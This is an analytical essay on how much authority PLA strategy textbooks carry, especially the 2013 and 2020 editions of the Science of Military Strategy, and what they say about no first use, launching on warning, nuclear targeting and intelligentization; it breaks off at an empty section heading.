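# Nuclear forces and military AI in the Science of Military Strategy and other PLA texts

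## What the texts are and how much authority they have

The Science of Military Strategy (战略学, *Zhanlüe xue*) is the title of two different Chinese military textbooks, each of which has gone through several editions. Both teach officers how a state prepares for war, deters its opponents and directs a war from the top, and both discuss nuclear weapons as part of that subject. China publishes little about how it would use those weapons, so foreign analysts often quote the two books, sometimes as if they were quoting a war plan. How much authority a passage has depends on who wrote it, for which readers, and which documents outrank it.

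China's armed forces, the People's Liberation Army (PLA), answer to the Communist Party through its Central Military Commission, which Xi Jinping chairs. The commission commands all the forces, including the nuclear ones. The land-based missiles belong to the Rocket Force, which was called the Second Artillery until the end of 2015. *War on corruption to strengthen PLA* (Li, 2026) reports that in January 2026 the defence ministry announced investigations of a commission vice-chairman, Zhang Youxia, and another member, Liu Zhenli, and that a ministry spokesperson called the cases a major achievement of the anti-corruption campaign. Because commission members can lose their seats, the institution behind a book is a better guide to its standing than a general's name on the title page.

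China's declared policy is never to be the first to use nuclear weapons. The government made this no-first-use promise on the day of its first nuclear test, in October 1964, and has repeated it ever since. That leaves the nuclear forces one wartime task, a strike in reply to a nuclear attack, which PLA writers call nuclear counterattack. *China's Science of Military Strategy (2013)*, published by the Federation of American Scientists, cites the analyst Michael Chase's finding that the 2013 textbook reaffirms no first use and allows only "retaliatory nuclear counterstrikes". The promise doesn't specify when China would retaliate, however. A country can reply after enemy warheads have exploded, or it can launch on warning, after its sensors detect the attack but before the warheads arrive. A short passage on launching before impact is one reason the 2013 book attracts so much attention.

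The PLA divides its modernization into mechanization, informatization and intelligentization. Mechanization means engines, armour, aircraft, ships and missiles. Informatization means building forces and operations around networks, sensors and data. Intelligentization is the next stage, in which artificial intelligence (AI) and autonomous systems shape weapons, command and operations. Joel Wuthnow (2021), in China Brief's *What I Learned From the PLA’s Latest Strategy Textbook*, also lists robotics, nanotechnology, biotechnology, hypersonic weapons and big data analysis under intelligentization. The stages overlap, and the 2020 textbook still describes wars as informatized, with intelligentized features that are growing more visible (p. 185). A passage about intelligentization may therefore not be about AI at all, let alone AI in nuclear command.

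### Two series under one title

The Academy of Military Science, the PLA's leading research institute, publishes one of the two series, and the National Defense University, which trains commanders from the rank of senior colonel (one step below major general) upwards, publishes the other. Wuthnow dates the Academy's editions to 1987, 2001 and 2013, though other scholars date the first to 1988. The University published a book in 1999, a new one in 2015, and revisions of the 2015 text in May 2017 and August 2020.

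The 2020 book belongs to the University's series, although English-language accounts sometimes count it as the Academy's fourth edition. If a phrase about nuclear weapons appears in the Academy's 2013 edition but not in the 2020 book, PLA thinking may have changed, or a different group of authors may have written a different chapter for different readers. Comparing editions within one series is safer. Wuthnow compared the 2020 text with the University's 2017 revision and found it only ten pages longer (452 against 442), with one extra chapter, on joint logistics, and additions on wartime political work, intelligentization and a few other subjects. He concluded that the new version is not a fundamental rethinking of Chinese strategy.

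Thirty-five scholars wrote the 2013 edition under Major General Shou Xiaosong. The Chinese citation in the Union of Concerned Scientists' *Excerpted Text Science Military Strategy* (2015) credits the Academy's strategy research department and no individual. According to the China Aerospace Studies Institute, a US Air Force research centre that translates PLA texts, the PLA selected the book in 2011 as a priority research topic for the whole force, and the draft went through very high-level review. Michael Chase (2015), in China Brief's *Nuclear Policy Issues in the 2013 Edition*, found the book's coverage of nuclear matters much more extensive and detailed than that of the Academy's previous edition.

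The Academy's own translators put that earlier 2001 edition into English, and its press in Beijing published the translation as *The Science of Military Strategy* in 2005. In a review also titled *The Science of Military Strategy*, Andrew Erickson wrote that the book deserved close study because its two editors, both major generals, advised the Central Military Commission and the party's top leadership. He also suggested that readers ask what message the PLA meant to send by making the book available to foreigners. The same question applies to any PLA book sold openly, though less so if it is intended only for Chinese officers.

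Lieutenant General Xiao Tianliang, the University's deputy commandant, led the drafting team for the 2020 edition. One to three specialists wrote each chapter, and the team coordinated the whole so that it reads as one book. Its 25 chapters are in three parts, covering general theory, particular problems of strategy such as crises and wartime operations, and the development of each service. Nuclear matters are spread across these parts. Chapter 8 covers strategic deterrence, which in PLA usage means threatening force, by nuclear or other means, to stop an opponent from acting or to compel one to act. Chapter 20 covers the Rocket Force.

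### Why neither book is policy

China's formal military strategy is contained in the military strategic guidelines, not in either textbook. The Central Military Commission updates the guidelines from time to time and has not made them public in recent years. The textbooks lag behind them. Wuthnow notes one update in 2014 and infers another after the party congress of October 2017; the Academy had published its book in December 2013, before either. The postscript to the 2020 edition gives the new guidelines as a reason for revising, so that edition followed a decision the leadership had already made, perhaps as much as two or three years earlier.

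Wuthnow thinks the authors had probably seen the guidelines and other classified material and based some of their judgements on it. That is a good reason to take the books seriously, but readers can't tell from the text whether a particular judgement rests on a secret document or is a professor's own. It can also be unclear whether a passage is about China. Most of the 2020 edition's opening part discusses strategy in the abstract, without reference to the PLA, and much of the chapter on war planning could apply to any army, so a sentence about what a state may do in a crisis may refer to China specifically or only to states in general.

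Orders and regulations are made through a different procedure from textbooks. In 2024 Xi signed revised rules on military legislation, with 85 articles in 13 chapters. Xinhua's *Xi signs order to promulgate revised regulations on military legislation* (2024) described them as standardizing how the armed forces make law. In November 2020, three months after the University's textbook came out, the Central Military Commission issued a new outline for joint operations, which binds commanders as a textbook does not. The text of the outline is secret, as are the war plans.

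The 2020 *Science of Military Strategy* says in its postscript (p. 452) that a book by many hands "will inevitably have limitations and deficiencies". The English wording comes from a set of online reading notes, *The Science of Military Strategy 20*. An order would not end with such a statement, but Chinese academic authors write this sort of thing as a courtesy, so it proves little about the book's authority.

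The books arguably deserve a higher rating. Taiwan in Perspective (2015) quotes Joe McReynolds, an analyst of the Chinese military, who argued that the way the Academy writes its book ensures "something approaching an authoritative consensus within the PLA". McReynolds was writing about network warfare, but his argument also applies here, because dozens of authors and a high-level review tend to weed out eccentric opinions. The resulting consensus concerns concepts, including what officers should understand and which terms they should use. It is good evidence of how PLA strategists think, but much weaker evidence of what the commission has decided. On disputed points, it may be only wording vague enough for everyone to accept.

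The China Aerospace Studies Institute overstates the books' authority. It introduces the 2013 edition as a "capstone document" on China's current military strategy, and uses the same phrase for the 2020 edition in *In Their Own Words*, its series of translations. The phrase implies that the books are the highest-level documents on that strategy, but they rank some way below that. Wuthnow's label, "doctrinal teaching materials", is more accurate.

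### A ranking of sources

Chinese texts on nuclear weapons and military AI range from party documents to magazine articles, and a reader can't tell from a quotation alone which kind of text it came from. This section covers the kinds of text from most to least authoritative.

| Rank | Kind of text | Examples | What it can establish |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Party and state documents | Defence white papers, party congress reports, government statements on no first use | Declared policy |
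| 2 | Binding regulations | The 2020 outline for joint operations, the 2026 Regulations on Military Theory Work | What units must do, so far as the contents are public |
| 3 | Institutional textbooks and manuals | The 2013 and 2020 editions, a 2004 manual for the missile force | What officers learn, and which concepts an institution endorses |
| 4 | The military newspaper's institutional voice | Articles by the "PLA Daily commentator" | The line the leadership wants the troops to hear |
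| 5 | Individual commentary | Signed articles, books, interviews | Which arguments are in circulation |

The more authoritative texts provide less detail, because party and state documents are short and general and the regulations are mostly secret. Nearly everything specific about how a nuclear counterattack would unfold, or where a machine might take over part of a commander's work, comes from the lower three ranks. The ranking also does not settle every conflict between texts. A newspaper commentary from last month can be a better guide to the current line than a higher-ranking textbook from 2013.

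Five questions help in judging a text's authority: who issued it, whether it presents an institution's argument or one person's, who reviewed it, whether it prescribes action or explores options, and whether other texts repeat the point. The first three favor the 2013 *Science of Military Strategy*, which was issued by the Academy of Military Science, written collectively and checked by senior reviewers. The fourth is harder to answer because the book moves between describing established policy and arguing for improvements, sometimes on the same page. Repetition varies by passage. The no-first-use policy appears in texts of every rank, but the line on launching before impact needs much more checking.

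Newspaper articles need the most care because two texts on the same page can carry different levels of authority. PLA Daily is the newspaper of the Central Military Commission. Some of its articles, such as *深入学习贯彻习近平党建思想*, a call to study Xi's thinking on party building, carry the byline "PLA Daily commentator" and no personal name. That byline marks the paper's institutional voice. An article by a named colonel on the theory page is the colonel's own argument. Its publication shows that the editors considered it within the permitted range of views, but the paper has not adopted it.

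The 2013 Science of Military Strategy itself gives a reason to be cautious about statements by individuals. According to the Federation of American Scientists, it advises that a single message from the top of the government down to the lowest levels often strengthens deterrence, but that deterrence sometimes works even better when different people say different things. A fierce article by a retired general might therefore be a private opinion or a deliberate signal, and the wording alone will rarely show which.

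### The Regulations on Military Theory Work

The PLA changed how it produces texts of this kind on 1 March 2026, when the Regulations on Military Theory Work took effect under an order signed by Xi. PLA Daily's *推动军事理论科研高质量发展* (2026), an article on raising the quality of research in the field, defines military theory broadly, as systematic knowledge about war, national defence and the building of armed forces, meant to guide how those forces develop and fight. This definition plainly covers a strategy textbook.

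The PLA has not released the full text of its regulations on military theory work. Xinhua's *Xi signs order to promulgate regulations on military theory work* (2026) reports that they have seven chapters and 52 articles, including rules for drawing up and issuing development plans and for registering, sharing, evaluating, promoting and later reassessing research results. Tang's *PLA Reshapes Military Theory Development System for Future Warfare* (2026) adds detail from a ministry spokesperson's explanation and a series of PLA Daily articles. According to Tang, each unit's party committee now has overall responsibility for theory work, management departments coordinate it, research units run the projects, and "key clients", meaning those who will use the results, are responsible for applying them. Projects go through initiation, proposal review, implementation, validation and acceptance. Joint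 groups of recognized experts, peers and likely users evaluate the results.

The PLA complained that under the old arrangements researchers set their own agendas, chased quick results and exaggerated them. Xi has been asking for better theory since 2016, according to Tang, and did so again at a conference on the subject in October 2024. The regulations make this an obligation. They also allow annual supplements and mid-term adjustments to research plans, because the PLA worries that the next technical breakthrough could make a theory of operations out of date. The regulations also provide for a separate track to protect unconventional early-stage ideas from ordinary review.

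For foreign readers, the new process matters mainly because it determines who reviews a text. A work that comes out of it will have had a sponsor, a formal evaluation and an intended user, so it will deserve more weight than one its author wrote independently. It is doubtful that outsiders will be able to tell the two apart, because the PLA has no obvious reason to publish its evaluations. The 2013 and 2020 editions came out long before the process began. Even a theory that passes every stage is not binding until the commission puts it into an order.

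Tang goes further and argues that an overhaul at such an early stage suggests the PLA has no clear plans for military operations, including an invasion of Taiwan, in the next year or two. Rules about research management are weak evidence for this, because an army can plan and train for a war while its theorists are still revising their texts.

A later article gives three PLA writers' view of where strategy textbooks fit in this scheme. In *加紧构建中国特色军事理论著作体系*, first printed in PLA Daily and carried by China Military Online in November 2026, Xu Jianhua, Jing Bo and Zhou Liang sort works of military theory into four classes. The leading class expounds the party's military thought and the strategic guidelines. Another covers joint command, training and military management. The study of strategy belongs with military history in a class of basic academic disciplines, where it is meant to complement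 the textbooks. The remaining class is for frontier research on space, networks, unmanned systems and the trend towards intelligentized war. In judging all of these works, the three writers put political standards ahead of scholarship and usefulness in battle.

This is individual commentary under the ranking above, and it never mentions the new regulations. Its three authors want theoretical works broken down into technical handbooks, procedural guides and combat scenarios to take them "from the bookshelf to the battlefield". They would have no reason to ask for this if the books already served as operating instructions. They also want such works to rebut foreign critics and shape opinion abroad, which is a Chinese version of the point Erickson made earlier about the 2005 translation.

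### Reading the texts in English

Most people who quote these books have read them in English, and the English title, *Science of Military Strategy*, is slightly misleading. The Chinese title, *Zhanlüe xue*, contains no word for "military", and *xue* is the ordinary ending for a field of study. "Strategic studies" would be a fair translation, and it sounds much less like a master plan.

The China Aerospace Studies Institute produced the English 2020 edition with automated translation software, and people then corrected some of the output. For readers interested in AI, the most serious error is that intelligentization (智能化, *zhineng hua*) often appears as "intelligence". Chinese has separate words for machine intelligence (智能) and the intelligence gathered by spies and satellites (情报), but English uses the same word for both. *The Science of Military Strategy* explains on page 452 that it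 was revised because warfare is shifting from informatization to intelligentization, and Wuthnow translates the sentence that way. In the machine translation, warfare seems to be shifting towards "intelligence", which a newcomer could easily take to mean espionage. The 2020 edition also has a new section on strategic reconnaissance and early warning (pp. 217–219), which is about collecting intelligence, so a search for "intelligence" in the English text will return passages on both subjects.

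The English text also garbles "nuclear and conventional", which matters because the Rocket Force operates both kinds of missile. PLA writers abbreviate the phrase to 核常. Here 常 is short for "conventional", but by itself it means "often" or "ordinary". If software misses the abbreviation, a reader could mistake a statement about the whole missile force for one about its nuclear part, or the reverse.

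Even a careful human translation can mislead. The standard English translation of 威慑 (*weishe*) is "deterrence", which most English readers will understand as discouraging an attack. The Chinese term also covers pressing an opponent to do something, so a passage about "deterrence" may describe coercion.

The remedy is to check the Chinese wherever an argument depends on a single phrase. This is easy for the nuclear passages of the 2013 edition, because the excerpts from the Union of Concerned Scientists, which Gregory Kulacki translated independently, include the original Chinese and its page number beneath each one.

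## The 2013 edition on deterrence and nuclear counterattack

The Academy of Military Science's 2013 edition covers nuclear strategy in about nine pages (pp. 170–178). It also has a short passage on modernizing the nuclear forces (p. 148) and a section on the Second Artillery (pp. 228–235). Two US analysts, Gregory Kulacki and Michael Chase, published close readings of this material in 2015. Kulacki translated 21 excerpts, which make up the Union of Concerned Scientists' *The Chinese Military Updates Chinese Nuclear Strategy*, and Chase wrote two articles for China Brief. They agree about most of what the book contains and disagree mainly about two sentences on page 175 on launching before an enemy's warheads explode.

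Chase found no major change in nuclear policy. The 2013 *Science of Military Strategy* still holds that the main use of nuclear weapons is to deter. It traces this view to Mao Zedong and Deng Xiaoping and notes that Deng called nuclear missiles "deterrence forces" (pp. 141–142). It places nuclear weapons at the core of a wider system of strategic deterrence that also includes conventional, space and cyber forces (pp. 228–229). It also presents them as a valuable mark of China's standing as a major power (pp. 230–231), a reason for having them that gives little indication of how China would use them.

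### Why the authors thought the deterrent was weakening

The 2013 Science of Military Strategy explains on page 171 why China's nuclear position was becoming more complicated. It says the United States had made China its main strategic opponent and was building missile defences in East Asia that made Chinese retaliation less reliable. It adds that India's nuclear strength had grown quickly and that the Korean nuclear problem had no early solution in sight. Another concern is conventional prompt global strike, an American plan for non-nuclear weapons that could hit a target anywhere on Earth within about an hour. The book also predicts more pressure on China to join arms control talks as the United States and Russia cut their own stockpiles.

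*China's Nuclear Forces Feeling U.S. Pressure* (Kulacki, 2015) reports that Chinese strategists feared the combination of missile defence and conventional strike would permit a disabling first strike on China's small nuclear force. Conventional weapons could destroy many of China's missiles on the ground, and American interceptors would then face only the few that survived. The threat was partly a future one, since the 2013 edition describes what global strike would do to China "as soon as it becomes an actual combat capability".

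American arms reductions did little to reassure the authors. The 2013 edition argues that the United States could rely less on nuclear weapons because its conventional advantage and its missile defences were both growing (pp. 170–171). It adds that the United States was keeping the people, technology and infrastructure needed to expand its arsenal again quickly (p. 171). The edition considers nuclear war much less likely than during the Cold War, but warns that a conventional war could still escalate into one, and that most nuclear states had refused to promise no first use.

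### The limits on deterrence

The authors then set three limits on what China's nuclear weapons are for, all on page 172.

The deterrent applies only to nuclear-armed states. China promised from its first day as a nuclear power not to use or threaten to use nuclear weapons against states or regions that have none. Kulacki (2015), in *The Chinese Military Updates China's Nuclear Strategy*, pointed out that this matters to China's non-nuclear neighbours, some of which have territorial disputes with it.

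The deterrent also applies only to nuclear attack and nuclear threats. The 2013 edition says China will not use it to discourage non-nuclear military action, and adds that its effect in such cases is "not evident" anyway. This judgement about effectiveness makes the limit more believable than a promise alone would. In Kulacki's translation, the limit makes the purpose of the deterrent "progressively more focused". He took "progressively" as a sign that China had narrowed its policy since an earlier manual for the missile force, which had allowed for nuclear threats in response to certain conventional attacks. But the Chinese term (进一步) simply means "further", and may mean only that this limit narrows the deterrent further than the previous limit, which had confined it to nuclear-armed states. The phrase is therefore weak evidence that the policy changed over time.

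In line with no first use, China deters by retaliation alone. The deterrent effect comes from having the strength to do unbearable damage in reply, and from the possibility of doing it. A small force that has to survive a first strike can't guarantee retaliation, but deterrence only requires that an attacker can't be sure of escaping it.

These limits are hard to reconcile with the fear of conventional strikes on page 171. If American conventional missiles destroyed part of China's nuclear force, the United States would not have used nuclear weapons, and nothing on page 172 would permit a nuclear reply. Kulacki lists among the book's positions that China will not answer conventional attacks with nuclear weapons, and he is right about the general rule. But the lines that state the rule do not address the hardest case, a conventional attack on the nuclear missiles themselves. On page 171, The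 Science of Military Strategy says only that such an attack would leave China in a "passive position" and weaken its deterrent.

On page 173, the 2013 edition recommends "an appropriate degree of ambiguity" about China's nuclear strength and the size and timing of its retaliation, on the reasoning that having to guess makes an opponent's decisions harder and so gets more deterrence out of a limited force. This ambiguity does not extend to whether China would strike first. It does extend to whether China would retaliate before or after the enemy's warheads explode, a question that comes up on page 175, so the authors may have been content to leave that passage vague.

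### Targets and restraint

The book's previous edition had no section on using nuclear weapons in "actual combat" (实战). Chase warned against translating the phrase as "nuclear warfighting", which suggests strikes meant to disarm an enemy or limit the damage it can do.

The 2013 edition assigns China only one nuclear use, retaliation, and sets several requirements for it (pp. 175–176). The top leadership must keep control of the decision. The forces must be protected well enough to survive, which the book calls the basic prerequisite. Because few weapons may be left, China should aim them at key points where they would affect the wider strategic situation. The book also calls for unified planning of targets and timing, since the Second Artillery and the navy both had nuclear missiles. Without unified planning, two services that had each lost part of their forces might hit the same target twice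 and leave another untouched.

The 2013 *Science of Military Strategy* compares attacks on military targets with attacks on cities (p. 175). Attacking military targets has political advantages and helps a state seize the initiative, but it takes many accurate and powerful weapons. Destroying an opponent's nuclear forces usually also takes a pre-emptive strike, so the book associates this choice of target with strong nuclear powers that follow offensive strategies. Attacking cities kills great numbers of people and causes profound shock. It needs fewer and less capable weapons, and the timing of the strike is less critical.

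Kulacki concluded that a Chinese reply would target enemy cities and not military capabilities. The comparison favors that reading, since it associates military targeting with a kind of state that China says it isn't. But the translated passage discusses both options without stating which China would choose, and the advice to strike at key points could cover a headquarters or a port as well as a city. A safer reading is that the 2013 edition explains why a small retaliatory force would suit attacks on cities.

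On page 176, the 2013 *Science of Military Strategy* calls for a nuclear counterattack that causes damage the opponent cannot bear, while China controls the attack's strength, pace and range of targets. The aim is not to win a nuclear war. Kulacki translates the next part as saying that China should avoid "the situation of a nuclear counterattack", which makes little sense because the passage is about how to carry one out. The Chinese term there is 核对攻, which means two sides attacking each other with nuclear weapons. The passage therefore means that China should retaliate once, hard enough to shock the opponent, in a way that does not start a nuclear exchange.

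A single strike has to be terrible enough to stop the enemy but also recognizably restrained. Kulacki explained that the strike would shock the attacker into recovering the restraint it had lost, and that the attacker would see that China wanted neither revenge nor victory. China would also hold some surviving weapons in reserve so that it could retaliate again. Chase similarly read the aim as deterring further escalation or ending the conflict on acceptable terms. This approach depends on the enemy recognizing China's restraint, but a government that has just lost a city may not see losing only one as moderation. The translated passages do not describe how China would communicate that restraint during a nuclear war.

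The remaining pages (176–178) express both support for arms control and distrust of it. The 2013 edition says that arms control lowers the risk and cost of nuclear war, but that large nuclear powers also use it to protect their own advantage and weaken their rivals. It argues that cuts would hurt China more because its forces are small, and that China should not act hastily when it cannot judge an opponent's motives. It advises developing the force now so that China has "the initiative" in later negotiations, which weighs against reading the edition as a promise to stay small.

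### Launching before the warheads explode

The passage on launching early (p. 175) is two sentences long in Chinese. The first sets conditions for a quick launch, and the second gives the reasons for allowing it.

The 2013 edition does not list the conditions it means by "when conditions are prepared." In practice they would have to include sensors that can detect an attack, communications that still work, and missiles that crews can fire within minutes. China had little of this when the book came out. Kulacki (2017) reports in *Chinese Military Strategy* that even four years later, China stored warheads and missiles separately under different commands and trained crews to put them together after an attack. A Chinese missile engineer told Kulacki that the existing missiles were not designed for continuous alert. The phrase therefore probably refers to some future time. The satellites and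 silos that China has built since then are part of the evidence from its deployed forces.

The Chinese text joins "when necessary" to the preceding condition with "and", so having the equipment is not enough. Someone must also judge that an early launch is needed, and according to the rest of the book that can only be the top leadership. The 2013 *Science of Military Strategy* gives no test for necessity. An obvious one would be the size of the attack. If a hundred missiles were on their way, China could lose most of its force by waiting, but if the sensors showed only one, it would lose little and would find out whether the attack was real. Page 175 does not make this distinction, so the passage could describe a rare exception or something close to a standard procedure.

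**Confirming that the enemy has launched nuclear missiles at China.** Chase's "clearly determined" conveys the emphasis of the Chinese (确实判明) better than Kulacki's "confirming". The sensors have to show that missiles are in the air, that a particular enemy fired them, that they are heading for China and that they carry nuclear warheads. Infrared satellites can detect the heat of a launch and radars can track a missile later in its flight, but neither can show whether its warhead is nuclear. The 2013 edition expected the United States to acquire long-range conventional weapons and aim them at China's nuclear missiles, and such a strike could look much like a nuclear one on a screen. Under the limits on page 172, a conventional strike would not justify a nuclear reply, so a launch based on this mistake would be forbidden.

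As Kulacki noted, the 2013 *Science of Military Strategy* does not specify how China would confirm an attack. It also does not specify how certain the evidence must be, who vouches for it, or what happens if satellite and radar data conflict.

If China is to launch before the warheads arrive, explode and do actual damage, the flight time of the incoming missiles sets its deadline. A missile fired from the continental United States takes roughly half an hour to reach China, and one fired from a submarine nearer the coast can take much less. In that time, sensors must detect the attack, officers must assess it, leaders must meet or at least talk, and their order, which cannot be reversed after launch, must reach the launch crews.

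The deadline also conflicts with the advice on the following page that China should control the strength of its reply. Leaders who launch before impact have to choose the size of that reply without knowing what the enemy will hit, how much of their own force would survive, or whether the attack is meant to be limited. Striking cities would not require such haste, since cities do not move and the 2013 edition says that attacking them makes fewer demands on timing, so the only military reason to hurry is to save the missiles.

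Page 172 allows nuclear use after an enemy "uses" nuclear weapons against China, so whether a counterattack launched before the enemy's warheads land fits no first use depends on when use begins. The 2013 edition evidently counts the launch as use. There is a reasonable case for that. An attacker that has fired ballistic missiles has made its choice and cannot call them back, so a state that fires second has not started the nuclear war, even if its warheads land first.

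This argument depends on the warning being true. If the sensors were wrong, China would have used nuclear weapons first and broken its promise by accident. Some Chinese experts rejected launch on warning for similar reasons. Chase, drawing on interviews with Chinese scholars in 2014, reports that they thought it inconsistent with no first use and potentially destabilizing. The 2013 Science of Military Strategy presents its view as obvious, but experts in China disagreed about it at the time.

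The passage ends with two military benefits, smaller losses and a nuclear force better able to survive and hit back. Kulacki translates the losses China would avoid as "great losses" and Chase as "greater losses". The Chinese (更大损失) supports Chase. The comparative might suggest that the nuclear force has already suffered some damage, perhaps from a conventional strike, before the nuclear missiles are launched, but it might equally be an ordinary way of saying "heavier losses than otherwise".

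The 2013 Science of Military Strategy does not discuss the risks. Chase called this omission disturbing, and Kulacki named some of the risks: a false or ambiguous warning, a technical fault, damage to the warning system, and poor judgement. This is a serious gap in a book meant to educate officers. It doesn't prove that the PLA overlooked these dangers, since other documents may deal with them, but page 175 gives no guidance on managing them.

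### A plan, an option or an argument

Kulacki at first treated the passage as a plan. In his 2015 report he wrote that the PLA "plans to address" its fear of a first strike by launching on warning if necessary, and called this a "shift to a launch-on-warning posture". In a blog post the same month he went as far as describing "a Chinese decision to rely on early warning technologies". But he was not entirely consistent. The post opens with the milder statement that China's military "may increase alert levels", and he conceded in the report that it was unclear whether China would begin to mount warheads on missiles in peacetime.

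Chase was more cautious. In China Brief, he described the passage as discussing "the possibility of adopting a launch on warning posture". RAND, the US research organization, also treated launch on warning as an option that China "may want to adopt" as its early warning improves.

In late November 2017 Kulacki asked some of the authors about the word "can" (可). By his account, they explained that, in their view, China could launch on warning without breaking its no-first-use promise. They were not claiming that China had the technical ability to do so or announcing that it intended to. The Academy, they said, does not assess technical capabilities or announce policy. They said they had written for the rest of the defence establishment and the political leadership, who would know what "can" referred to, and had not considered the effect on foreigners.

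Kulacki wrote that the conversation confirmed his original report, but it did so only in part. He now summarized the report as saying that China *could* put its weapons on high alert. The authors' explanation is compatible with that, but not with a "shift" or a "decision".

The authors' explanation calls for some caution. They gave it four years after publication to Kulacki, an American who had called their passage alarming in print, and they had an obvious interest in making it sound harmless. Kulacki also published a summary of the conversation rather than a transcript. But the explanation weakened his own earlier claims, which makes his account of it more credible.

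The 2013 *Science of Military Strategy* uses weaker wording in its passage on quick launch than in its recommendations or its account of how to conduct a counterattack. It says that the construction of nuclear forces "should" (应) centre on informatization (p. 148) and that China "should" (应) develop its strength to gain the initiative in arms control (p. 178). In a counterattack, it says, China "must" (要) both cause unbearable damage and control its strength (p. 176). The launch passage has only 可, which means "can" or "may", and the sentence has no stated subject. Kulacki supplied "we" and Chase supplied "one", and "we can quickly launch" sounds far more like a statement of PLA practice than "one can".

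The 2013 edition appears to favour launching on warning, not just to consider it compatible with China's no-first-use pledge. It lists military benefits of launching early and no drawbacks, and on page 148 it calls for the warning systems and quick reactions that would make it possible. Its readers included the leaders who could fund both. Kulacki described two remedies that Chinese strategists could propose if they worried that the force might not survive a first strike. China could build many more weapons, which Chinese nuclear experts told him would mean producing plutonium again and perhaps resuming nuclear tests, with considerable expense and even greater diplomatic harm. Or it could put its existing force on alert. In 2013, launching on warning was a way to protect the deterrent without a large build-up.

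The passage is therefore best read as an argument for keeping launch on warning available, addressed to people who could choose it. It is good evidence that strategists at the Academy considered launch on warning permissible and saw advantages in it, but not that the Central Military Commission had approved it. One of the generals involved told Kulacki that the 2013 edition was more "forward-looking" than its predecessors, which had responded to the Soviet threat and to the technology of the 1991 Gulf War. That fits a passage about forces China did not yet have. The 2020 edition calls for high alert, but it belongs to the other series and can't establish what the Academy's strategists meant in 2013.

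### Technology in nuclear command

The book requires the party's top leaders and the Central Military Commission to approve every significant act of nuclear deterrence and any nuclear counterstrike, whatever its scale, as Chase's second China Brief article reports (pp. 234–235). The rule guards against an unauthorized launch, but the slowest step, getting a few senior people to understand a warning and agree on a response, must then fit within the half hour available (p. 175).

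The 2013 *Science of Military Strategy* calls for modernizing the nuclear forces with informatization at the centre, and for strengthening command and control, strategic early warning and rapid response (p. 148). It also calls for mobile missiles that can survive an attack and penetrate defences. Better networks would get warnings to leaders and their orders to crews sooner.

The Second Artillery section (pp. 232–234) calls for a larger share of missiles with intercontinental range, because the main opponent is across the Pacific. It also calls for rapid mobile launch, missiles with several warheads each, and hypersonic glide vehicles, which manoeuvre at great speed on the way to the target. All of this would help the force survive an attack and get through missile defences. Most of it would be useful whether China launched before or after incoming missiles landed, so it is weak evidence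 of a preference for launching early. The passage on early warning (p. 148) is stronger evidence, although warning also helps a force that intends to wait, by giving mobile launchers time to scatter and leaders time to reach shelter.

Kulacki's 21 excerpts do not mention artificial intelligence. The Chinese words for "intelligent" (智能) and "automatic" (自动) do not occur in them, and neither "intelligent" nor "automated" appears in his English translation. The words may appear elsewhere in the book, but the excerpts include the passages on launching before impact and on technology in the nuclear forces, where a role for AI in nuclear command would most likely come up.

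The book's general picture of war points the same way. In the account of Iida (2022), in *PLA’s Perception about the Impact of AI on Military Affairs*, the 2013 authors held that war draws on materials, energy and information. Mechanized war had relied on the first two to destroy people and things, and in the informatized wars of the future information would become critical to victory (pp. 91–92). China's defence white paper of 2015 still described war as moving towards informatization. Only the 2019 white paper put intelligentized warfare "on the horizon". (Anyone checking this by its Chinese terms should know that Iida's opening sentence prints the characters for "intelligentized warfare" beside the English "informatized warfare", evidently by mistake.)

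Early warning involves some automation, because computers have to turn signals from satellites and radars into tracks that an officer can read. In a network that responds quickly, software will do more of that sorting. The 2013 *Science of Military Strategy* calls for faster warning and better command, and it keeps the decision to launch with the party's leaders. Anyone who quotes page 148 as a call for AI in nuclear command is reading a later debate into the text.

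The 2013 Science of Military Strategy recognises that networks create vulnerabilities. It expects future wars to include cyberattacks that paralyse an enemy's chain of command (pp. 91–92), and a nuclear force built around data links would be vulnerable to the same kind of attack. Kulacki found PLA strategists particularly concerned about the integrity of their own command systems. They thought space and cyber weapons could disable the information systems that leaders need in a crisis, just when those leaders had to act quickly. If a force that launches on warning lost a satellite or a radar during a conventional war, its commanders could have to guess whether a nuclear attack was about to follow.

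## The 2020 edition on deterrence and nuclear counterattack

The National Defense University's textbook discusses nuclear weapons in separate chapters, while the Academy's 2013 edition has a single nine-page section on them. Chapter 8 (pp. 126–141) treats nuclear weapons as one means of deterrence among several, chapter 20 (pp. 381–390) includes the Rocket Force's alert level and how fast it should launch, and part of chapter 11 (pp. 217–219) deals with early warning.

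The PLA National Defense University's *Science of Military Strategy (2020 Ed.) Chapter 8* (2020) never mentions the no-first-use promise or repeats the Academy's rule that China's nuclear deterrent applies only to nuclear-armed states and nuclear attacks. In chapter 20, the Rocket Force strikes back after an attack on China (p. 384), so the omission doesn't mean the University had abandoned the promise. But "deterrence" in chapter 8 can mean anything from a naval exercise to a nuclear threat, and the chapter often doesn't specify which.

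### How a threat is supposed to work

The 2020 Science of Military Strategy defines strategic deterrence as a form of military struggle. A state skilfully displays its strength and its resolve to use it, so that the opponent expects to lose more than it could gain, or more than it could bear, and has to back down, compromise or submit. The Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, has published the Chinese text beside an English translation. In the translation of this definition, "the country and the army" are forced to concede, which wrongly makes the deterring state the one that gives in.

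Deterrence needs strength, determination and communication. Military power is the core of strength, which also includes the economy, science and diplomatic influence. If a state lacks determination, its opponent will doubt that it would use its strength. The state must also communicate both, because they have no effect on an opponent that doesn't know about them.

The 2020 edition says that the opponent should understand the message correctly, but also that deterrence takes effect when the message produces fear and "cognitive confusion" (认知混乱). These two aims are in tension. Perhaps the edition means that China should be clear about its resolve and about what the opponent stands to lose, but less clear about when and how it would act. The Academy's text similarly called for some ambiguity about the size and timing of retaliation. Confusion about whether an attack has already begun is more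 dangerous, because a frightened government might then fire first.

Deterrence also depends on both sides reasoning in roughly the same way, for instance by wanting to avoid war and limit their losses. The 2020 Science of Military Strategy acknowledges that deterrence will probably fail against leaders who will fight to the death at any cost. It recommends studying the opposing leaders' psychology and behaviour and choosing the pressure accordingly.

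The chapter states openly that deterrence can compel an opponent to act as well as stop it from acting, which is hard to reconcile with China's nuclear policy. To compel a country with nuclear threats, a state has to threaten one that has not used nuclear weapons against it, and China has promised not to do that.

The chapter defines nuclear deterrence broadly, as either threatening to use nuclear weapons or showing the resolve to carry out a nuclear counterattack. Only the second fits China's declared policy. But the definition is meant to cover every nuclear power, and the chapter illustrates it with the American bombing of Hiroshima and Nagasaki, so it is poor evidence that China intends to coerce anyone with nuclear weapons.

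### Five types of deterrence and three nuclear levels

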